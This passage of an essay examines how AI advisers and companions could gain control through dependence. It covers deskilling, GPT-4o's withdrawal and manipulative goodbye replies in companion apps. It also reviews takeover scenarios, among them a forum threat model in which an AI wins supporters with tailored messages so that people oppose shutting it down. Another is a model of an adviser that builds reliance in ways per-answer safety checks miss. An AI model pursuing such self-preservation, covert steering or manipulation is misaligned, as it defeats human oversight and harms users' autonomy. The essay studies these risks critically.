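Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after AI is removed. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

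*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes lost skill as the most visible of the harms it discusses, because a doctor's test results get worse. But this shows only if someone tests her without AI. A hospital that recorded only her results with AI might see them improve while her unaided skill declined. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) makes the same point about firms, whose output can rise even if their workers have stopped learning.

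### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

People can also find it hard to lose an AI even when its replacement is more capable. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for more than a year. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

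Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest over GPT-4o's withdrawal. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user had named a companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Someone who believes this can't replace Rui by moving to another company's chatbot. Lai calls such ties "platform-bound companionship" and thinks they help explain why people protested instead of leaving.

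Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found a similar pattern in a larger collection of 61,846 posts written up to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only about 2 percent of all posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives or how to switch.

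Neither collection shows how common such attachment was, because the people who post under a protest hashtag are the ones who mind most. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing the model each day. This share would be 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and the figure may leave out free users who would have chosen the model if they could.

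OpenAI had reasons to want people to move on from GPT-4o. Wu notes that in April 2025 the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much, and later described GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Attachment could then keep an unsafe model in use. Users' attachment gave them enough influence to get GPT-4o back in August 2025, but OpenAI still made the decision, and protest in February did not change it.

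### Companion apps that answer a goodbye with pressure

Some companion apps make even ending a conversation harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes a test in which an AI posing as a user chatted briefly with six popular apps and then said goodbye, 200 times on each. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay: 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai.

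The replies used six tactics. The companion complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something she would miss, suggested that leaving would hurt it, pressed her to answer a question, ignored her goodbye, or described physically holding her back. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. When the chatbot replied with a neutral goodbye, people stayed an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer but had smaller effects. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample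 of conversations that continued after the goodbye, 75 percent of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

The participants had only just met the chatbot, and talking to it for another minute and a half does not amount to dependence. The experiment therefore can't show how the same words would affect someone who has confided in a companion for two years. The audit also doesn't show that anyone at the companies planned the tactics, since a model could have picked them up in training. But the companies can now run the same check themselves, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. The tactics could still drive customers away, because in a further experiment they made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

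### Three kinds of reliance

Any useful product is hard to give up, because people lose its benefits. This difficulty matters for control when a person who leaves would be worse off than if she had never started, or when the provider adds obstacles of its own. Three kinds of reliance differ in who gains from the difficulty and who could reduce it.

*Harmless reliance* is reliance that people can stop without losing much. *Brainrot* (2026) gives the example of adults who use a calculator after learning arithmetic. If the calculator breaks, they can buy another or work more slowly on paper. Pupils who practised with the tutor version of ChatGPT are another example, since they did no worse on the test than those who had never used it.

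*Accidental dependence* makes leaving hard, although nobody planned it or maintains it for profit. If the Polish endoscopists did lose skill, their hospitals gained nothing from it. The hospitals could make leaving easier by giving doctors regular practice without AI.

*Managed dependence* occurs when a provider benefits from users finding it hard to leave, and creates or maintains that difficulty when it could reduce it. This description fits a companion app that earns money from users' time and generates pleas for them to stay, if its owner knows about the pleas and lets them continue.

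Users' dependence on GPT-4o seems more accidental than deliberate, at least by the end, because a company trying to profit from their attachment would be unlikely to withdraw the model that caused it. The case is still mixed, since OpenAI earned subscriptions from people who were attached to the model, and it alone could decide how much notice to give them or whether to keep the model available.

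Accidental dependence can become managed without any change to the product. If a company learns that customers stay because they can't take their history elsewhere, and shelves a planned export tool to keep them, it is managing their dependence from then on. Employers can face a similar temptation. *The Capability Transfer* describes Caosun and Aral's "augmentation trap", in which a worker ends up worse off over her career than she would have been without AI. This can happen when the employer, who decides how she uses AI, plans less far ahead than she does. An employer who expects her to leave in three years gains from her faster work now and won't be affected by her lost skill later.

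### How much worse an adviser could get

An invented example shows how dependence gives a provider power. An AI adviser makes the right choice in 80 percent of a woman's financial decisions. She would be right in 70 percent on her own, but that figure falls by two percentage points for each year she doesn't practise.

| Years of relying on the adviser | Adviser is right | She would be right alone | How far the adviser can worsen before she does better alone |
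|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 10 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

At first, an adviser that fell below 70 percent would be worse than no adviser. After ten years it could fall almost to 50 percent and she would still do better to follow it. If she makes 100 decisions a year, the adviser's owner could spoil nearly 30 of them, for instance by steering her into the owner's expensive funds, and she would still not benefit from leaving. This margin has tripled only because she has become worse at deciding alone, since the adviser has not improved.

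This margin gives the company power over her even if the company never uses it. Normally a company has to keep its advice good because customers will leave if it gets worse, but the wider the margin, the weaker that check. The company may be honest now, but new owners could change the advice later, and she would have no good way to respond. Some philosophers define freedom as *non-domination*, or not being subject to another's unchecked power, however kindly it is used. On that view, her position is objectionable even if every recommendation is sound.

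The result depends heavily on how fast she loses skill. If occasional practice cut the loss to half a point a year, the margin after ten years would be 15 points instead of 30. Nobody has measured a steady loss of two points a year. The Polish study found a drop of six points within months, and the Norwegian trial found no clear drop. The loss also can't continue indefinitely, because guessing would get her half of yes-or-no questions right.

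The example also assumes that she has no other adviser. If a rival were right 78 percent of the time and switching were free, the margin would be two points, however unskilled she had become. If the rival lacked her history, and this made switching as bad for her as losing five points of accuracy, the margin would be seven. A rival limits the margin reliably only if it is independent, because two apps built on the same model could both get worse at once.

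Finally, her adviser's errors have to stay hidden. If she could spot the bad recommendations, she would overrule them and follow the rest, so the company would gain little by making some recommendations worse. If she sees no errors, she may stay even after the adviser becomes worse than she is, much as people without feedback did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. But if she overestimates her own skill, she may leave too soon. If she still thinks she is right 70 percent of the time after ten years, she will drop an adviser that has fallen to 65 percent, and then do worse alone.

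In the example she relies on the adviser completely from the start. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, let reliance and skill affect each other, which gives a mathematical form to McCord's worry that judgment weakens without use. In their model, θ is a person's skill, *a* is the AI's skill and *p* is the share of tasks she hands over, all between 0 and 1:

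change in skill = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in reliance = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, she learns from the tasks she does herself and loses skill through those she hands over, at a rate set by Δ. In the second, she hands over more whenever the AI performs better than she does, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The terms in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

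People in this model end up either highly skilled and working alone or unskilled and handing over everything, unless they are exactly on the dividing line. Suppose Δ is 2 and a person and the AI both have a skill of 0.5. She becomes fully dependent if she starts by handing over more than a third of her tasks. If both have a skill of 0.8, handing over more than a ninth is enough. A better AI therefore makes dependence more likely, and so does overestimating the AI. Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to real people, and its extreme outcomes partly reflect its simplicity. If people in the model can learn from the AI's answers, those who become dependent keep some skill.

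### What reduces dependence

Practising without AI directly addresses the loss of skill. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule work or simulation with the AI switched off, and to measure doctors' performance with and without it separately. If the AI helps, practising without it on patients could harm them, which simulation would avoid. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 percent without it, so a hundred practice sessions could mean missing adenomas in eight more patients. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that workers need to stay more involved as AI becomes more reliable, because it fails less often and so gives them fewer chances to practise.

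Tutoring modes build practice into the help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which the AI model LearnLM helped pupils correct misconceptions as well as human tutors did, though the trial measured only short-term results. A simpler method is to have users think before they consult the AI. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a study in which students had to come up with ideas first. They did no better at the time but gained the most on a later task without AI. All these methods require more effort from users, and an adult who only wants an answer can switch to a different chatbot.

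Portable data would make it easier to switch. If the user in the example could take her history to the rival, the margin would fall from seven points towards two. But an exported history would do little for the user who believed that Rui existed only in GPT-4o. For such people, Lai suggests archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o would remain available through its interface for software developers. But according to Wu, OpenAI stopped offering developers the version that followed ChatGPT's later updates four days after the retirement.

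A rival adviser limits the margin and can also reveal errors. If two independent advisers disagree about a pension fund, the user knows that at least one of them is wrong, even if she can no longer tell which. She can then ask for reasons, consult a person or put off the decision. This protects her only if she consults the rival while still satisfied with her usual adviser, when a second opinion seems least necessary.

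## Stories and scenarios of rule by advice

Nobody has yet ruled a society by advice alone, so the fullest accounts of how it could happen are stories and imagined scenarios. These aren't evidence that it will happen, but a story has to show how the adviser steers people, so readers can ask what those people know, what they could still do, and whether the arrangement could work.

### Machines that allow for disobedience

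Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", in which four Machines, one for each region of the world, plan the economy. They can't enforce their instructions, but people follow them because doing so has ended war, famine and unemployment. No human can check the Machines' work, because engineers built them in ten steps, using the artificial brain from each step to design a more complicated one.

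Then small things start to go wrong. A canal in Mexico is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine produces too little and World Steel produces too much. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, visits all four regions, and the official in charge of each gives him a harmless explanation. But Byerley finds that managers involved in each case belong to the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful people who oppose the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring the Machines' advice to discredit it, and he plans to outlaw the society.

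Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, argues that disobedience can't explain the errors, because the Machine treats a manager's disobedience as data and allows for it next time. If the world needs 110 tons of steel from a manager who always makes 10 percent more than he is told to, the Machine tells him to make 100. Calvin concludes that the Machines are causing the errors to ease their opponents out of jobs in which they could do harm. One opponent's plant fails after the Machine lets a more efficient one open in the same city, and he takes a lesser job there.

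People in the story know that the Machines run the economy, but not that the Machines are using the economy against their critics. When Byerley asks one about the steel error, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." The engineer in charge of the canal protests that the Machine changed its answer, but his superiors assume he is making excuses. People can still disobey, and Byerley can try to ban the society, though Calvin predicts that he would keep running into trouble.

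Asimov's best argument is that freedom to disobey gives little protection against an adviser that can predict disobedience. The cafeteria director controlled Tom's lunch through the same kind of feedback. This control works only if people disobey predictably. A steel manager who tossed a coin to choose between making 10 percent more and 10 percent less would spoil any single order, though such errors would largely cancel out across thousands of managers. Calvin's theory is also hard to refute, because she counts both good and bad results as signs that the Machines are working properly. Byerley could test part of it by checking whether members of the society lose their posts more often than other managers who made the same decisions.

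### Advice that is always better

"The Whispering Earring", which the blogger Scott Alexander posted under the heading *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), is about a magic earring that advises its wearer. The story never mentions AI. The earring first whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it. From then on, its advice is always better than anything she would have thought of, though not always the best possible. It advises her first on major decisions, then on bedtimes and breakfast. Eventually it tells her which muscles to contract, in a language she comes to obey by reflex.

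A book records the lives of 274 people who wore the earring. None regretted following its advice, everyone who disobeyed it regretted doing so, and most became rich and loved. But the priests who prepare the dead for burial tell an investigator, Kadmi Rachumion, that the wearers' neocortexes, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, had wasted away. He puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it in a vault.

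The earring passes Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test. It also discloses the danger at the start, and a wearer can take it off whenever she likes, but she gradually loses the judgment she would need to decide to do so. Wearers would report only satisfaction if surveyed, so Kadmi needed evidence from people who had seen inside the wearers' skulls.

Readers questioned the story's assumption that following good advice destroys the ability to think. One commenter pointed out that the earring would be a learning aid if people learned faster with it than without it. Another proposed wearing it for a day or two a week, and taking it off for a month if it ever gave advice for which he could see no plausible reason. That rule could work, but only for someone who adopted it early, while he could still judge whether a reason was plausible.

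A third reader complained that the wasted brains make the danger too obvious. He imagined glasses that make good choices look attractive, so that an honest trader seems well dressed and salad tastes amazing. The wearer would set the glasses' strength and feel that every choice was her own. The glasses are closer to a nudge than the earring is, because they change how options appear without giving instructions. They would also be harder to give up, because the wearer would never hear a voice to blame.

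### The 2026 dispute over the earring

In 2026, readers argued online about whether a wearer would lose anything that matters. The earring's defenders say it preserves her because it pursues her goals so well. In their view, she still loves her family and lives the life she wanted, and if her brain no longer holds her memories and tastes, then the earring must. They compare it to medication that helps people with attention deficit disorder do what they already wanted to do. Their opponents reply that the earring makes the better decisions in her place. They compare her to a chess champion who would win more games by copying a computer's moves but would do less of the playing himself.

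Both sides refer to stories by Greg Egan in which people carry a jewel in their heads that learns to predict everything their brain will do. Once the predictions are perfect, surgeons can remove the brain. The jewel makes the choices its owner would have made, including the bad ones. If Tom would have chosen cake, so does his jewel, but an earring would choose salad if that would make him happier. Showing that people survive as jewels therefore isn't enough to show that they survive as earrings. The defenders must also assume that an improved version of someone is still the same person.

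They need two further assumptions. One is that people survive as long as their memories and character continue, whatever carries them, a view close to Derek Parfit's. The other is that the earring does carry them. The story describes wearers as leading successful lives, but not whether their characters stay the same. To make a wearer happy, the earring has to predict her reactions, which it could do without being her. It might also drop any habit of hers that didn't add to her happiness.

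The opponents have to assume that making a decision matters apart from how it turns out. They also have to explain why this is true of choosing a career but not of moving the muscles of speech, which people seldom control consciously. A reasonable answer is that self-government requires people to make the decisions that express or revise their standards, and they can leave the rest to habit, medicine or advisers. On this view, medication that improves a patient's attention is harmless because she still decides how to use that attention.

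The opponents' assumptions are easier to accept, because they only have to claim that the wearer no longer governs her life, which could be true even if she survives. The defenders must claim that the earring *is* her, since otherwise something else is governing her. One reader saw nothing wrong with a life lived so well, whoever was living it. Scott Alexander asked her whether she would swallow a worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and lived her life better than she could. Someone who would swallow it is at least consistent, but even she would have trouble applying the defence to a present-day assistant, which a company runs for millions of people and can change overnight.

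### A guardian that nobody sees

The earring's wearers knew they had an adviser, but in *Life 3.0* the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes an AI that hides so well that many people doubt it exists. This "protector god" has almost unlimited knowledge and power, and it makes people happier only in ways that preserve their feeling of being in control. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises this scenario and eleven others from the book, including a "benevolent dictator", an AI that everybody knows is running society and enforcing strict rules.

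Tegmark's examples of "unnoticeably small nudges or miracles" are not nudges in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. The AI might have given Hitler a fatal stroke in the 1930s. It might avert a nuclear war in a way that looks like luck, or plant ideas for inventions in people's sleep. These interventions control events directly or put thoughts into people's heads, and nobody gets an option to accept or refuse. People can still do whatever the AI doesn't prevent, but they can't object to its rule because they don't know about it.

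Staying hidden limits what the AI can do. It has to let some preventable suffering happen. Tegmark compares it to British codebreakers in the Second World War, who acted on only some of their warnings about German submarines to avoid revealing that they had broken the code. If a group of political leaders would normally have about ten strokes a year, one extra stroke would pass for chance, but thirty extra would start an investigation. The AI may also hold back human technology so that nobody becomes able to detect it.

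Tegmark's scenario is weak evidence about less powerful systems, because it starts from an AI that could already do almost anything. He suggests an origin in which people knowingly hand control to an AI, which later erases their knowledge of it. Because the AI hides only after it has control, its hiding can't explain how a weaker AI would gain power.

### Winning support before seizing power

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an online forum post, imagines an AI that can shape beliefs on a large scale but can't yet seize power plants, factories or weapons without risking detection and shutdown. It runs in one large data centre and can't move without losing much of its ability. Its safest strategy is therefore to surround itself with a "cocoon" of supporters who would oppose switching it off.

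The AI gives different audiences different messages. It offers believers something close to a religion. It tells more sceptical people that a partnership between humans and AI will renew the economy. It hints to the most cynical that it will win anyway, so they had better join in. Each group that sees through a simpler message has a reason to let others keep believing it. The company that owns the AI tolerates these messages because they keep users engaged.

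People in this scenario know about the AI and can see the movement around it, but they don't know that its different messages all serve one plan. They could still switch the AI off, though fewer and fewer of them would want to. The protest over GPT-4o's retirement is a modest real-world parallel, though there is no evidence that the model planned it. Users' attachment delayed the retirement but did not prevent it.

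The post concedes that the scenario depends on unusual conditions. AI would have to remain for a long time at a stage where it can win over large populations but can't take power directly. One AI would also have to be far ahead of the others, because if there were many strong ones, some would probably try a quicker route to power. On a scale where 10 is most favourable to the threat, the post gave the world 2 for having a single dominant AI, 2 for having a movement that would protect one, and 8 for how unthinkable it had become to shut down or severely restrict AI in general.

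Hidden persuasion had little effect in the eight-week chatbot experiment, but a movement can recruit openly, which works much better. Telling believers and cynics different things is a weakness, because a journalist could collect the AI's messages to each group and publish them side by side. The post's answer would be that the cynics already know and the believers wouldn't listen, but that doesn't cover the large group in between.

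### Losing influence with no one steering

Each of these four scenarios has an adviser or ruler with an aim, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI or person set out to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. About 60 percent of America's national income pays for labour. A government that depends on workers' taxes has reason to keep workers healthy and reasonably content, and it would have less reason to do so if it depended on taxes from AI profits instead.

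Competition could then remove people from decisions even if nobody wanted that. Suppose one insurer has staff review every claim its AI rejects, while a rival skips the reviews and charges 10 percent less. Many customers would like a human to review their claims, but most choose the cheaper policy because one customer's choice won't keep the first insurer in business. The first insurer then has to drop the reviews or close.

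Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may grow richer while AI systems make more of the economic decisions. In the absolute kind, people struggle to afford even land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss, because incomes and economic growth would look healthy. Even people who noticed might fail to stop it, because companies that profit from replacing workers could use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

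Gradual disempowerment is not soft control, because nobody is directing what people do toward a goal, so finding and stopping a culprit wouldn't end it. Kulveit and colleagues also think it could happen even if every AI did what its developers intended.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight back. People can also act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation of losing influence to AI could therefore cause a social upheaval before the loss occurs.

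The objection is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider attempts to protect people's economic power through politics and culture. They expect those attempts to lose to richer opponents, but they can't show that they always would. Jedlička can't show that resistance would come in time or succeed, either. He also lists attachment among the forces that could change the course of events, and people attached to an AI may fight to keep it, as GPT-4o's users did.

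*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a large loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if the surviving people have also lost every realistic means of regaining it, so dependence alone doesn't qualify.

### What a soft takeover would need

An AI, or whoever owns it, would need four things to take over a society by advice:

1. Most people use the adviser for decisions that matter.
2. Its advice pushes many different choices towards the same end.
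3. People depend on it, so that ignoring it costs them more than following it.
4. Nobody independent of it can check its advice or replace it.

Wide use is the easiest to achieve, but it brings little power by itself. A billion people could ask an assistant for recipes without giving it any control over how they live. Asimov's Machines were powerful because they advised on questions that somebody had to settle every day, such as how much steel to make.

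Steering many choices towards the same end is harder. Suppose an assistant slightly biases 100 decisions, each by one unit. Biases in random directions mostly cancel out, typically leaving a total of about 10 units, while biases in the same direction add up to 100. An owner could align the biases deliberately. Shared training methods could also align them, because companies that all reward their assistants for users' approval may give them similar biases without agreeing to do so.

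But a consistent bias also leaves a pattern, which an auditor could find by reading enough advice or by comparing groups of users. Personalisation would make this harder. The Machines gave a stubborn manager and an obedient one different instructions for the same purpose, so an auditor might see no common direction in the instructions alone and would have to compare the results.

### How an adviser could build dependence

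An AI that can only talk may seem safe because people are free to ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, replies that this is true of a single exchange but not of a long relationship. A driver whose assistant gives good directions stops checking them, and after a year she can't reconstruct the route by herself. In Oberman's mathematical model, a person follows the advice with probability ε in each round, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes:

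new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

The adviser's message builds reliance at rate η, and reliance fades at rate δ. The factor (1 − ε) slows the growth as she approaches complete reliance.

The adviser is rewarded with the user's approval. The adviser can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser also rate its answers more highly, because they question those answers less. In his example, a message that builds reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units. It also raises a new user's reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and each round of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5 percent.

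In a conversation of 15 rounds, building reliance in the first round gains the adviser a total of 0.097 units, which is less than the adviser gives up to do it. In a conversation of 16 rounds, the gain is 0.102 units, so the adviser does better by building reliance. If the relationship has no end, the best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows the advice about 47 percent of the time. The adviser doesn't have to want power for this to happen. Safety checks on one answer at a time would not reveal a problem, because no single answer changes much.

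The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If reliance faded by 5 percent a round, building reliance would never be worthwhile in this example. Nobody has measured these rates in real users, although the Claude conversations suggest that people often approve when an assistant takes over their judgment. People in the model also never think about the advice and form their own plans, whereas a real driver might guess from an odd turn that there is traffic ahead and plan a different route.

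Oberman finds that a limit on reliance, set from outside the relationship, would protect part of what the person being advised can still achieve by herself. Sessions short enough to reset her reliance would remove the adviser's reason to build it. However, a person's reliance is harder to reset than an assistant's memory, because her habits remain after the memory is deleted. Neither measure would undo the effects of advice she has already followed. Neither would stop her skills from fading, an effect the model doesn't include.

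### Rival advisers and other checks

Competition seems the most obvious obstacle to a soft takeover, since a rival adviser can expose the first one's errors and give people an alternative. Asimov avoids this obstacle by giving each region one Machine and having each Machine assume that the other three are correct. The Machines would therefore repeat one another's mistakes instead of exposing them.

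Real rivals could fail in a similar way if they ran on the same model or learned from similar ratings. And if users reward the assistant they find easiest to rely on, a company that refuses to build reliance will lose customers to one that does. The insurers show the same problem across a whole economy, since competition between them removed the human reviewers. Competition is a fairly good defence against a takeover by one adviser, but it can speed up gradual disempowerment.

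Human checks can weaken without anyone abolishing them. Officials, judges and journalists may come to use the adviser in their own work, and Oberman points out that the people who enforce a limit on reliance are also users. But these checks can work with only a few independent people. Kadmi was one man, and he wore the earring for only two hours. He succeeded because the priests told him what they had seen and the authorities followed his recommendation. An auditor today would likewise need access to a company's data and a regulator willing to act on her findings.

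### Whether there is a line to cross

People could limit the control they give to AI even if, as some argue, a soft takeover would never cross a clear line because people would give up control in small, convenient steps. There may be no particular day on which the driver stops being able to find her own way, but people often draw lines on gradual scales. Countries set a legal limit for blood alcohol, for example, though no single sip makes someone unsafe to drive. Similarly, a company could let an AI draft contracts but not sign them, and the cautious reader of Alexander's story drew his line at advice he could see no reason for.

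Such rules are most useful when people set them in advance and somebody else enforces them, because a person who has grown dependent may keep moving her own limit. In Oberman's example, lengthening every conversation from 15 rounds to 16 is enough to change the adviser's best strategy, and a user could see no sign of the change.

Some lines are also clear when people cross them. Asimov's engineers crossed one when they built a Machine that no human could check. The research director of the company that makes the Machines knows this and admits it frankly, but only after Byerley asks him to inspect them for errors.

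## Where guidance becomes control: the tests compared across the cases

A physiotherapist teaching a patient to climb stairs after an operation watches each attempt, changes the exercises when he struggles and usually gets the result she wants. She controls his recovery in the same sense that a thermostat controls a room's temperature, and few people would object. Reliable results and adjustment to resistance show how much control someone has, but not whether anyone should worry about it. Philosophers and lawmakers have proposed several tests for that, each of which works well in some cases and poorly in others.

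### Whether leaving is easy

Steering passes Thaler and Sunstein's test if it forbids no option, does not significantly change anyone's economic incentives, and is easy and cheap to avoid. The test distinguishes well between choice engines, since only the mildly paternalistic ones clearly pass.

The whispering earring also passes, but it should fail because its wearers lose the judgment they would need to take it off. Schubert's stricter condition requires an exit that people can use in practice, even if using it takes some mental effort. That helps only if somebody checks again later, because an exit that people can use in the first year may be unusable by the tenth.

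Whether a nudge "forbids no option" depends on what counts as the same option, as Nissan-Rozen points out in *Libertarian Paternalism and Susan Hurley's Political Philosophy*. Thaler and Sunstein also define a nudge as anything that changes real people's behaviour but that perfectly rational people would ignore. The two definitions agree only if a rational person could never care about the setting of a choice. In one famous nudge, Schiphol airport put a picture of a fly on its urinals to improve men's aim. A man might reasonably dislike urinating on images of living creatures, and the airport has taken away his option of a plain urinal.

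Whether a companion app removes an option when it answers a goodbye with pressure also depends on how the option is described. The user can still close the app whatever the companion replies, but five of the six apps in De Freitas and colleagues' test often removed the option of leaving on good terms. Similarly, OpenAI offered a more capable model to everyone who lost GPT-4o, but the user who had named a companion Rui did not see the new model as the same thing.

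Nissan-Rozen takes a solution from the philosopher Susan Hurley. Two options are different if we need the distinction to make the best sense of the person as someone who responds to reasons. People can be mistaken about which distinctions matter to them, so neither the company's view nor the user's settles the question. This is plausible, but it makes the test much harder to apply, because a regulator would have to know each user well instead of just counting clicks.

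### Whether the steerer could defend the method in public

Rawls's publicity principle requires only that a government be willing and able to defend a policy to its own citizens, so a government can meet it without telling anyone about the policy.

The Reddit experiment clearly fails, because the researchers could not have continued after telling the forum that they had invented their life stories. A company would have similar trouble defending an assistant that secretly argued against its users' economic views while helping them with a spreadsheet.

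The principle leaves out a method's effects, which a company may not know even when it defends the method in good faith. Ranked feeds are an example. X publishes its code, and a company can openly defend ranking posts by how likely people are to react to them. But X's users would not have learned from the published code how long the ranked feed would keep influencing whom they followed.

The principle is also weaker when applied to companies. Thaler and Sunstein were thinking of a government that citizens can vote out. A company's users can only leave, and if they depend on its product, the company may not need to persuade them of anything.

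Bovens's requirement that people can spot the particular nudge is stricter. In the version Schubert adopts, a watchful person must also be able to identify the intention behind the nudge, so that she could alert others if the government went too far. A pension default meets this condition if the form states the preset rate and the reason for it, but subliminal advertising does not. A slanted writing assistant falls in between, because a watchful user could spot a strong slant by reading the suggestions closely but could not detect a one-point shift in opinion. Only an auditor with data on many users could detect an effect that small.

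### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Secrecy seems to make the eight-week chatbot manipulative. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, makes secrecy central to manipulation, which it defines as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. A company that gives its writing assistant a hidden slant fits this definition, since few users recognise the slant's influence.

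The definition does not cover a companion that begs its user to stay, because the user can see what it is doing, but Robert Noggle's account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) does. He argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulator himself thinks they should meet. The manipulator might do this by lying, or by stirring up guilt that he knows the person doesn't deserve. A company that believes its companion has no feelings, but still has it plead that leaving will hurt it, is openly manipulating its users.

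Noggle's account is harder to apply to Feed O, the hypothetical feed that changed its users' tastes, because it could have done this without anyone at the company having a view about what users should like. Michael Klenk's account requires less of the manipulator. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2021), he argues that a manipulator wants to influence someone and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reason to go along. A company that ranks posts by engagement fits this description if it doesn't care whether a click comes from interest or rage.

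But Klenk's condition also seems to cover the pension default. An employer who enrols people automatically relies on their inertia, which gives them no reason to save. Strictly applied, the condition makes the employer a manipulator even if he announces the default and most of his staff, like Edna, are grateful. A defender could accept this and say that manipulation is sometimes harmless, but then we would need another test to identify the harmful kind.

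The disclosure experiments favour Noggle and Klenk over the view that manipulation has to be hidden, because people who knew which side a chatbot would take still moved towards that side. Unless good arguments explain the whole shift, disclosure did not solve the problem. Secrecy still makes manipulation worse in practice, because people don't complain about what they haven't noticed.

Using someone's biases is not always objectionable either. Schubert points out that people can agree to it, and even do it to themselves, for example by rearranging their fridge to hide tempting food. Users of the one sec app did much the same when they chose which apps it should delay.

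### Whether people approve by their own standards

Sunstein's test is whether steering leaves people better off as judged by themselves. It works well when the steering doesn't change the standards they judge by, as with Edna's pension or a driver's satnav, but fails when it does, as with Bob's new taste for conspiracy theories.

Schubert gives a reason to doubt that asking people beforehand will always solve the problem. People have limited attention and willpower, so they form many of their preferences on the spot, influenced by their surroundings. A new user of a feed may have no settled view about how much politics she wants to read. In that case she has no earlier preference for the feed to distort, and we have to judge whether it forms new preferences in an acceptable way.

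In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed that, roughly, a desire is a person's own if she paid attention to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted had she paid attention, provided nothing impaired her ability to reflect. Bob would have resisted, so his new taste fails the test. A user whose feed led her from celebrity gossip to chess might well have had no objection. The test can therefore separate two changes that look identical in a company's engagement data. It also rules out the earring, whose wearers had lost the ability to reflect. The test's weakness is that somebody has to work out what a person would have thought about a process she never noticed.

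As Nissan-Rozen presents her view, Hurley thinks people govern themselves by continually interpreting what they care about, and that they can do this only by relying on others. A nudge that prompts someone to reconsider can therefore strengthen her autonomy. By the same reasoning, an adviser weakens a user's autonomy if the user stops discussing her decisions with anyone else.

Schubert thinks that nudges seldom damage autonomy. He sees a greater risk to what he calls agency, a person's lifelong work of making herself into someone in particular, which she may neglect if everything becomes too convenient. He suggests asking whether a nudge could be something the person has voluntarily handed over. The people who let Claude run their romantic correspondence handed over each message voluntarily. But after a hundred exchanges, some may have come close, without ever choosing to, to what the philosopher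 Mikhail Valdman describes as outsourcing self-government altogether, which means giving up the final say over one's actions instead of merely taking advice.

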